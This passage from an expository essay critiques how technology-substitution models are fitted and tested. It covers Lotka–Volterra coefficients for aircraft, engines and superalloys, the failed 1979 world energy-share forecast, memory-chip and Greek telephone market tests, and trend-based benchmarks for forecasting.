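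They tested this on three layers of technology: passenger aircraft, the turbofan engines that power them, and the heat-resistant superalloys in the engine blades. They chose one measure of performance for each layer and collected data from 1960 to 2010. Each layer has an equation with terms for its own growth, for technical difficulty (which takes the place of crowding) and for the influence of neighbouring layers. Performance is not a population, as with engine efficiency earlier, but the coefficients can still be estimated in the same way:

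| Effect of | On | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Aircraft | 0.256 |
| Aircraft | Engine | 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Superalloy | Engine | 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Engine | Superalloy | 2.13 × 10⁻¹³ |

Zhang and colleagues treat the last three coefficients as zero. They infer that better engines improved aircraft, but that better aircraft did not improve engines and better engines did not improve superalloys. They conclude that subsidies for finished products may not be enough and that governments should consider funding key components and materials directly. They caution against generalising from one simplified case and note that the coefficients may have changed over time.

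The tiny numbers look more like products of the software than measurements. Two different effects have the same value to three digits, 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. That value is also 100 times the gap between 1 and the next larger number in standard double-precision arithmetic.

The method probably explains this. Zhang, McAdams and colleagues (2018), in *Technology Evolution Prediction Using Lotka–Volterra Equations*, had recommended deciding in advance whether an interaction is positive or negative and searching only on that side of zero. They used a "trust region reflective" algorithm, a type that MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, lists for problems with such bounds. This type of search stops just short of zero if the best value is zero or on the excluded side. The 2018 fit, which covered only aircraft and engines, gave a similar result, with coefficients of 0.260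 and 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁴.

An estimate at the boundary means that the smallest permitted value fitted best. How much worse would a larger one have fitted? The 2018 equations make it possible to check. They measure performance on a scale where 1 is the best of the period, and the two other terms in the engine's equation are so small that its growth rate is practically constant:

engine's growth rate = 0.0345

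Now suppose instead that aircraft do help engines:

engine's growth rate = 0.0183 − 0.0135 × (engine performance) + 0.03 × (aircraft performance)

If the engine in the second version starts about 13% higher in 1960, the two engine curves are within about 1% of each other from 1970 onwards. In that version, aircraft contribute two to three percentage points of the engine's roughly 3.4% annual growth from 1975. Almost the same history is therefore compatible with no trickle-down and with a lot of it. The versions are hard to tell apart because aircraft and engines improved together after 1970, like the two technologies in the table of identical curves. Only data from the 1960s could separate them, and the starting value was also one of the unknowns.

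The near-zero coefficient for superalloys has a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues mention that superalloys had already reached 87% of their 2005 performance when turbofans took over in the 1960s. With a coefficient of 0.03, they would have added 2.6 percentage points to the engine's growth at the beginning and 3 at the end, a contribution so steady that it could easily be absorbed into the fitted estimate of the engine's own growth. The 2018 paper even recommends merging the effect of any mature component into the growth rate as a simplification. The 2019 study instead suggests that new materials matter for inventing an engine but not for improving it later. That may be true, but a near-zero coefficient is not evidence for it.

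Even the large coefficient is less informative than it looks, because engine thrust in the 2018 fit follows an almost perfect exponential curve. Any other quantity that grew by 3.45% a year would have improved the aircraft fit just as much. We have reason to believe that engines matter for aircraft from engineering, not from this fit.

### Intervals for the iPhone and iPad

The easiest remedy is to report how uncertain each coefficient is. *On inverse product cannibalisation* does this for Apple's iPhone and iPad, using quarterly sales up to early 2018. The full model has ten coefficients for the period when both products were on sale. It explains 85% of the variation in sales but leaves the size of the iPhone's total market almost unknown, with an estimate of 8,706 million units and a 95% interval from −196,462 million to 213,876 million.

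A reduced model with six coefficients explains 84% of the variation. It estimates the iPhone's market at 1,886 million units, with an interval from 1,595 to 2,178 million. This is a clear statistical improvement over the full model, whose four extra coefficients added almost nothing to the fit.

The narrower interval depends on the reduced model's two assumptions, that the iPhone can win every customer the iPad has not yet reached and that the iPhone does not affect the iPad. Guidolin and Guseo, who devised the model, chose this version partly because the full model had estimated the parameter for the first assumption at 42, when it was meant to lie between 0 and 1. The interval for that estimate ran from −1,233 to 1,318, so it gave little reason to set the parameter to exactly 1. In the reduced model, the effect of iPad users' word of mouth on iPhone sales is −0.196, with an interval from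 −0.467 to 0.075. Guidolin and Guseo interpret this as competition, but the interval does not exclude a small benefit.

In simulations by Karami and colleagues, short or noisy records sometimes produced fairly narrow intervals that missed the true value. They recommend checking how often intervals from simulated data contain the true value.

### Information from outside the record

If the sales figures don't determine a coefficient, the missing information has to come from somewhere else.

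The simplest constraint is a known limit on the market. For example, the number of households with a refrigerator cannot exceed the total number of households. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the limit, but they would trust it only if independent evidence sets that limit. Modellers can also make two technologies share one fixed market, or require their market shares to add up to 100%. This removes unknowns, but it assumes that a newcomer cannot enlarge the market, as ice-making machines seem to have done. If modellers use only shares, two technologies also provide just one independent data series, because each share determines the other.

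Bayesian methods allow softer limits. The modeller starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and the data narrow it. Sandberg and colleagues tried this on simulated S-curves with a true ceiling of 1, using five noisy points from before the midpoint. Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it.

That improvement is smaller than it seems, because the spread of the estimates also rose, from 0.14 to 0.19. A forecaster with a single record would typically have been about as far off either way. The prior also helped, because it treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average equalled the true ceiling before any data arrived. A real forecaster would not have that luck, and with short records a badly chosen prior can largely determine the estimate.

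Adding another record of the same process improves the estimates more than lengthening a single record. In a simulated epidemic, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto found that 60 measurements left the worst-determined parameter uncertain by 1,757%. A longer record with 80 measurements reduced this to 474%, while splitting 80 measurements evenly between two epidemics with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%.

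The spread of a technology can't be restarted, but the same technology reaches different countries at different times and in different circumstances. *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* proposes a way to combine such records. Each record has its own coefficients, but the model assumes that they all come from a common distribution, so the better records help to constrain the coefficients of the poorer ones. The method therefore relies on the cases being alike. The paper tested it on simulated populations of lynx and hares in related regions, whereas the rules and prices that affect a technology may differ greatly between two countries.

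The most convincing remedy is to measure the mechanism separately. In Mercure's theory, the speed of replacement is (F₁₂ − F₂₁)/τ. The lifetime τ can be estimated from registration and scrapping records, and the preferences F from surveys of buyers. A modeller can then calculate the coefficient without using the sales curve and check the result against it. If the two don't match, something in the theory is wrong, whereas fitting the coefficient to the curve would have hidden the mismatch. For aircraft, the equivalent would be to trace whether money from airline orders paid for research on engines. Such data are expensive to collect, and old surveys rarely included the necessary questions.

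### Coefficients that change over time

Constant coefficients are often unrealistic. The 2018 aircraft paper predicts that they will change, for example when an economic crisis cuts research budgets. Letting them vary never worsens the fit, because the modeller can still choose constant values.

In the extreme case, the interaction coefficient takes a new value every year. If plywood's growth rate is a + cx, where x is sales of strand board, some value of c always matches that year's growth exactly. The model then fits any record perfectly, and the fit gives no information about next year.

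Using ten-year periods reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of the housing cycle, the coefficient was +0.01 in one decade and −0.005 in the next. Suppose sales of strand board then rise from 40 to 60 units. If the latest coefficient still applies, plywood's growth rate falls by ten percentage points. If the average of the two applies, it rises by five. Both assumptions fit the past equally well, so the forecast depends entirely on which one is chosen, and the equations don't provide a basis for choosing.

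Restricting how the coefficients vary over time can help. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto simulated two species whose interaction coefficients changed over time, and generated 60 observations with 10% noise from three starting conditions. They used neural networks, which are very flexible formulas, to learn how the coefficients changed. A model with 630 adjustable parameters and one with 14 fitted these data about equally well. On two new starting conditions, the large model's errors for the second species were 30.4% and 7.6%, and the small model's were 26.4% and 0.7%. The two models were also trained by different methods, so the difference in errors may not be due to size alone. Both tests covered the same period as the original data, so neither model had to predict how the coefficients would change next.

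*Residual-loss Anomaly Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the coefficients in short overlapping periods to detect when they change, using a simulated predator–prey system that switches between three sets of coefficients. This method could help a historian who suspects that a new building code changed the competition between plywood and strand board. To make a forecast, a modeller would also need to know what triggers the next switch.

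Escobido's formula, which makes the interaction depend on a technology's size, is at least a rule of that kind. Adding spending on new houses to the plywood equations would give another, but anyone using it to forecast plywood sales would first have to forecast that spending.

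## How forecasts made this way have turned out

A curve can fit every past figure closely and still forecast badly. A held-out test checks for this by fitting the model to data up to some date and comparing its projection with the later data. Researchers have run such tests on fuels, memory chips, telephone companies and aircraft, with very mixed results.

### Is a few percent of the market enough?

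Fisher and Pry thought that once a new technology had won a few percent of its market, it would go on to replace the old one completely, so the early figures would be enough to plot the rest of their substitution curve. The physicist Cesare Marchetti applied this idea to coal, oil and other energy sources in *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975). He wrote that the destiny of each seemed "completely predetermined in the first childhood".

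However, small errors in the early figures can shift a forecast by years. Suppose a technology takes five years to go from 1% to 3% of its market. On a logistic curve, it reaches half the market about 15 years after that. If the first figure was really 1.2%, reaching half takes three years longer. If subsidies had doubled the technology's early pace and then stopped, it takes 31 years instead of 15.

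The last case is common in energy. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) observed that new sources often spread quickly at first, with outside money, and slow down at 2% or 3% of the market. Natural gas sometimes kept up its early pace until it reached 10%. When a source had not yet slowed down, Marchetti and Nakicenovic had to guess its later pace, usually from earlier substitutions in the same country or region.

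Nuclear energy is a counterexample to the claim that a technology that gains a few percent of a market will go on to replace an older one completely. Its share of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or fuels such as petrol) rose from about 2% in 1977 to roughly 6% in 2000, then fell to about 4% by 2023.

### The great energy forecast

Marchetti and Nakicenovic, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear energy as products competing for one market. Using world data from 1860 to 1974, they plotted the logarithm of f/(1 − f), where f is a source's market share. This turned each logistic curve into a straight line with only two numbers to estimate.

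With more than two competitors, the shares can't all follow logistic curves, because they would soon add up to more or less than 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic solved this by giving the oldest source that was still growing whatever the others left over. Suppose wood has 5% of the market, coal 30%, gas 20% and nuclear energy 2%. Oil gets the remaining 43%. Ten years later the others have 3%, 24%, 26% and 4%, so oil still has 43%. After another ten years they have 2%, 19%, 33% and 8%, and oil is down to 38%. Oil's peak follows from the other shares, so no one has to estimate its date. Once oil's decline is close enough to a straight line on the logarithmic plot, the method extends that line and gives the remainder to gas, the next-oldest source.

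This is a restricted kind of competition, because sources already in decline keep declining at a fixed rate however fast newer sources grow. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed nearly double the growth rate for nuclear energy, most of the lost share came from gas, and coal hardly changed. They found this "very refreshing, if unexpected", but it follows from the rule.

They had good reasons to trust the method. The lines fitted a century of data closely, through two world wars and a depression. A new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to half of the world market. They also tested the method on the past, using only data from 1900 to 1920 to project each fuel's share to about 1970. The largest error they mention is about 7 percentage points, for gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920. In a similar test, Marchetti projected oil's share of American energy up to 1970 with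 an error below 1%, using data from 1930 to 1935 according to the text, or 1930 to 1940 according to the chart's caption.

These results were impressive, but the tests were not blind. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had derived their rule for when a source's peak ends from substitutions they had already seen. They could also explain away exceptions. They noted that the French figures, which had a kink during the Second World War, would fit again if the five years of occupation were removed.

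They expected coal to disappear fairly quickly and gas to play a very large part for fifty years. They expected solar, geothermal and fusion energy to remain negligible over the same period. Nuclear energy's history was too short for them to estimate how fast it would grow, so they assumed a share of 6% in 2000, with 10% as an alternative.

Devezas et al. (2008) compared the forecast with what had happened by the end of the century:

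| Source | Forecast share, about 2000 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |

The forecast was 15 percentage points too low for coal, 12 too low for oil and 27 too high for gas. The shares for these three fuels leave 13% for everything else, so they probably come from a version with more nuclear energy than the cautious one, which had 6%. The cautious version would have put gas even higher, but its figure for nuclear energy was about right. Nuclear energy was the one source whose growth rate Marchetti and Nakicenovic had chosen mostly by judgement.

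Some national forecasts were further off. Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted that oil would virtually vanish as a primary energy source in West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands by 2000. They suggested that cars might run on liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol instead. In 2000, cars still ran almost entirely on petrol and diesel.

The forecast for the world was still wrong in 2023, when oil supplied about 32% of primary energy, coal 26% and gas 23%, according to the Energy Institute's annual statistics.

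### Why the lines parted

The energy researcher Vaclav Smil dates the break to 1973, the year of the first oil crisis. In a passage that Devezas et al. quote, he argues that many forces then began to reshape the energy system, and that substitution gave way to "largely stable energy shares". If Smil is right, the forecast began to fail almost as soon as its data ended. A forecast that held shares at their 1973 levels would have been roughly ten percentage points too high for oil in 2000, but much closer than the model for coal and gas.

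Smil and Marchetti disagreed about whether anything could change the system's course. Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew about the oil crisis, but argued that large price changes in the past had not altered the pace of substitution. They also pointed out that oil had displaced coal while coal was still plentiful, which is a good objection to the idea that scarcity alone drives such changes. But their argument about prices extrapolated from past crises to a new one, and Smil's account fits the later data better.

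Another problem is that the world is not one market. Suppose a rich country uses 100 units of energy, 20% of it from coal, and a poor country uses 20 units, 70% of it from coal. Coal's combined share is 28%. If the rich country then cuts coal to 15% of its energy, and the poor country cuts it to 65% while tripling its total energy use, coal's combined share rises to 34%, although its share fell in both countries. China's rapid growth after 2000, most of it fuelled by coal, had a similar effect. A logistic curve fitted to world shares has no term for this effect.

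The method got two directions right, since oil's share fell after the 1970s and gas's share rose. Its inventors, Marchetti and Nakicenovic, were also careful in places. They called their projections exploratory, and Marchetti wrote under one of his charts that he intended it only to illustrate the method. But he also concluded from such charts that the choice was to "go nuclear or bust". He dismissed demands for an explanation of why the curves worked, on the grounds that "laws work or don't work" and only tests can decide, a standard that his own law failed to meet.

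Later modellers have kept the logistic curves but changed what they apply them to. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) fits the substitution model to data since 1965 and finds a very different pattern from the previous century's. It treats coal and oil as one competitor, gas as another and renewables other than hydropower as a third, and projects that each will have around 30% of the market by the middle of this century. This disagrees sharply with Marchetti's forecast, which came from the same family of models and ruled out a sizeable share for solar energy or fusion before 2050.

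The new forecast can't be checked yet, but it requires coal and oil to lose share much faster than they have since 2000. Together they supplied about 62% of the world's energy in 2000 and 58% in 2023, a fall of less than a fifth of a percentage point a year. To reach 30% by 2050, their share would have to fall by about one point a year. The combined figure also hides how little coal's share has changed, although the original model predicted that it would collapse.

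A third version divides fuels into solids, liquids and gases. An article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that this model's 2007 forecast agreed well with data for 2005 to 2015. The forecast succeeded, but the test was easy because shares change so slowly that assuming no change also works well for ten years. The article's prediction that gases will dominate the world market from around 2030 is a harder test.

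### Memory chips and the Bass model

Memory chips replace one another within a few years, so forecasts about them can be checked sooner. *A Modified Lotka–Volterra Model for Diffusion and Substitution* (Hung, Chiu and Wu, 2017) used quarterly market shares from 2005 to 2013 for DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Manufacturers kept moving to finer production processes, which fit more chips on each wafer of silicon. The paper classed processes finer than 90 nanometres as new and the rest as old, then repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 80 and 70 nanometres.

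Their main rival model was the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new products:

N' = (p + qN)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and M is the number who ever will. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt without influence from earlier buyers, for example because of advertising, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers persuade others. If p is zero, N follows a logistic curve. The Bass model has no term for a competing product.

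Hung and colleagues compared it with the ordinary Lotka–Volterra equations and with a modified version in which the two shares must add up to 100%. They fitted each model up to seven different stages of the substitution and forecast the remaining quarters. The table gives the average error for the new processes, in percentage points, for the earliest stage, when they had about half the market:

| Dividing line | Quarters forecast | Bass | Ordinary Lotka–Volterra | Modified Lotka–Volterra |
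|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 26 | 17.1 | 91.9 | 0.5 |
| 80 nm | 13 | 40.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 70 nm | 21 | 29.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The average error was half a percentage point over six and a half years, but in 19 of those 26 quarters the new processes already had at least 98% of the market, so their share was easy to predict. In the latest test at the same line, which covers 17 quarters, the modified model's average error was 0.16 points, compared with about 0.35 for a constant forecast of 100%.

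The first six quarters, when the new processes rose from 55% to 93%, are the ones that matter. The modified model's errors over all 26 quarters add up to 13 points. Even if all of that error fell in the first six, the average there would be about 2 points, which is still very good. For comparison, a straight Fisher–Pry line through the shares of early 2006 (2%) and mid-2007 (40%) is off by an average of 6 points in the first six quarters and 1.8 over the whole test.

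That crude line also beats the Bass model by a wide margin, although the two should give similar curves. This is probably because Hung and colleagues did not fix M at 100% in the version they tested, so the curve could level off far from the real ceiling. They also let the shares in the ordinary Lotka–Volterra model add up to any total. The comparison therefore mostly shows the benefit of requiring shares to sum to 100%.

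This result doesn't show how the two generations of chips interact because, as in the Fisher–Pry case, the sign of the interaction has no meaning when two shares must add up to 100%. Hung and colleagues point out that the Bass and Lotka–Volterra models reduce to the same equation under this constraint. The modified model also wasn't always the best. With the line at 80 nanometres and data up to a 90% share, its error was 0.86 points, compared with about 0.73 for the ordinary version.

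Forecasts of revenue were much worse than forecasts of shares. When Hung and colleagues fitted the ordinary Lotka–Volterra model to revenue up to the halfway point at 90 nanometres, its forecasts for the new processes were off by 93% on average. Chipmakers had expanded their factories for the Windows Vista operating system, which sold poorly, and the financial crisis of 2008 followed. Both kinds of chip lost revenue, so their shares hardly changed. But a chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory also needs to know how large the market will be.

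Two of the same researchers had earlier applied the modified model to shops. In *A modified Lotka–Volterra model for competition forecasting in Taiwan's retail industry*, Hung, Tsai and Wu (2014) forecast the shares of convenience stores, supermarkets and other types of shop over 10 to 100 months, and report smaller errors than with the Bass and ordinary Lotka–Volterra models. But they smoothed the monthly figures with a 12-month moving average before dividing them into fitting and test data, so every "future" figure in the 10-month test includes at least two months from the fitting period. This overlap affects the longer tests less.

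### Telephone companies in Greece

The clearest use of the predator–prey form in a forecast comes from telephones. When European governments opened fixed-line calls to competition, the new companies had no networks and depended on the former monopoly's lines. In *Dynamic estimation of markets exhibiting a prey–predator behavior*, Michalakelis, Christodoulos and colleagues (2012) therefore treated the former monopoly as prey and all its challengers together as a predator. The predator–prey form suits this case better than most because it is the kind of exception Escobido had allowed for.

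Michalakelis and colleagues' detailed example is Greece, with 20 quarterly figures from 2001 to 2005. They fitted the equations to the first ten quarters and forecast the other ten. They report a mean squared error equivalent to about 2 percentage points, but it is unclear whether this describes the fit or the forecast. If it describes the forecast, the model did well, because assuming no change from the tenth quarter would have been wrong by about 6 points on average. They did not test a rival model.

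The data are a bigger problem. The challengers' share rises by exactly 0.5 points in each of the first four steps, by about 3.4 points in each of the next four, and then by about 2.1. Real customers do not switch so evenly, and the quarterly figures appear to be linearly interpolated from annual ones. If so, the ten quarters contain only about three independent observations. Worse, the tenth figure would lie on a line that ends in the thirteenth quarter, so the fitting data would already contain information about the period to be forecast.

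Fitted to all 20 quarters, the model matches the data closely and projects that the former monopoly's market share will fall to 47.8% in about eight years. Michalakelis and colleagues expected the share to fall by 1 to 2 points per quarter over the next few years. But switching had almost stopped, and the share had fallen by less than one point in total over the last seven quarters.

The forecasts assumed that prices and regulations would stay the same, but price changes can move customers between competitors, as they did in Britain. BT, the former monopoly, charged almost twice as much as its competitors for national calls until 2004 and lost customers. It then became the cheaper option and won some of them back.

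### Aircraft, skyscrapers and a fairer opponent

Technology forecasts are rarely tested on held-out data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reviewed studies of technical performance published up to 2022. Of the 327 studies read in full, only 25 clearly described their methods and data and also measured forecast errors on held-out figures.

Four of the 25 studies used Lotka–Volterra equations, and Zhang was first author of all four. One fitted the equations to the heights of concrete skyscrapers from 1950 to 1996 and forecast later heights. Another used aircraft and engine data up to 1998 to forecast the years to 2010, and a third used data up to 2000 to forecast the fuel efficiency of aircraft in 2016. In these three studies, the equations gave more accurate forecasts than both a logistic curve and Moore's law, which here means growth by a constant percentage. The fourth study gave a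 range for each forecast of aircraft performance from 2004 to 2008, and every actual value fell within its range.

These are the best results for the equations so far, and they cover long periods. Still, three of the four studies concern aircraft, and a good forecast doesn't show which interaction coefficients are right, for the reasons given in the discussion of short records. The forecasting methods the equations were compared with were also weak. A smooth curve fitted to fifty years of data may not pass through the latest figure, so its forecast can be wrong from the first year.

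J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond proposed a better opponent in 2016, which the same review describes. Their forecast starts from the latest value and continues the average yearly change of the recent past. It also assumes that each year adds a random shock, so the forecast comes with a statement of how wrong it is likely to be. If σ is the typical size of a shock, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster has m past yearly changes, the typical error after τ years is

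σ√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend exactly. With σ = 0.1 and five past changes, the typical error is about 11% after one year and a factor of 1.7 after ten years, when most of it comes from the uncertain trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested this forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies, repeatedly using six years of data to forecast costs in later years. They expected the cost of solar panels to fall by about 10% a year, which would reduce the price to a sixth of its 2013 level by 2030. They also gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be higher than in 2013. Readers can check whether such forecasts state their uncertainty accurately by counting how often actual costs fall within the predicted ranges.

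This is a fair benchmark for Lotka–Volterra models because it uses only the technology's own history. If equations with six or more coefficients don't forecast more accurately than it does, then including information about a rival has not improved the forecast.

The same method works for market shares when applied to the logarithm of f/(1 − f). In the memory-chip data, the five quarterly changes up to mid-2007 give a forecast of 92% for the new processes a year later, with a 90% range from 56% to 99%. The actual share was 84%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic drew their lines to 2000 and beyond without giving a range. The 7-point error for gas in their own trial was alone a reason for readers not to take 52% too literally.

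The review also covers a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues that compared trend-based forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with expert estimates. The trend-based forecasts were more accurate overall, but both methods predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

### The forecasts nobody published

Published tests probably make the models look better than they are. Researchers have little reason to write up a new model that forecasts worse than a straight line, and editors have little reason to publish it. The review contains hints of this. A "step and wait" model, two neural networks for patent trends, a combined model for robotics, Zhang's simplified Lotka–Volterra equations and the modified version for memory chips all did better than their rivals in the papers that proposed them. By contrast, a comparison of two older methods on patent data found that neither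 was best in every case.

Some of these models surely did outperform their rivals. But a model's inventor usually also chooses the data, the cut-off date and the rival models, and already knows the later figures. Marchetti and Nakicenovic were unusually thorough, examining about 300 cases, and they report a good fit in all of them. However, they were fitting past data, and the forecasts for 2000 failed despite the same good fit.

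Forecasts published before the events are much better evidence. Few exist, and the largest failed. Organisers of a fair contest could collect the data, withhold the latest years and let several teams forecast them with any models they like, including a simple trend.

### When the forecasts did well

The successful forecasts mostly concern substitutions that were already well under way. In the memory-chip study, the new processes had at least 40% of the market before the earliest forecast began. The study therefore does not support Fisher and Pry's claim about substitutions that have reached only a few percent of the market, although people might easily cite it as support.

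Having only two competitors also helped. Six generations of memory chips were on sale together in the third quarter of 2007, and Hung and colleagues made the problem manageable by combining them into old and new. But a manufacturer who wants the share of a single generation then has to subtract one forecast from another, and their errors can add up. Marchetti and Nakicenovic could not avoid having several competitors, and because of their rule for dividing the market, errors in their forecasts for coal and oil carried over into the one for gas.

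A forecast's length in calendar years matters more than its length relative to the speed of the substitution. Chips finer than 90 nanometres went from 2% to 98% of the market in a little over three years, and the models could track almost all of that change. The energy forecast for 2000 was shorter relative to the substitution, covering only about a quarter of the time a new fuel normally needed to win half the world market. But its 25 years were long enough for oil crises, new regulations and the end of the nuclear building boom.

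The remaining condition is a stable market, in which prices, rules and the set of competitors stay roughly as they were. The chip market met this condition even during a financial crisis, because the crisis hit old and new chips alike. The British telephone market no longer met it once BT cut its prices. Stability is also the hardest condition to check in advance. In 1979, a century of almost straight lines looked like excellent evidence of stability, but it did not guarantee that the stability would last.
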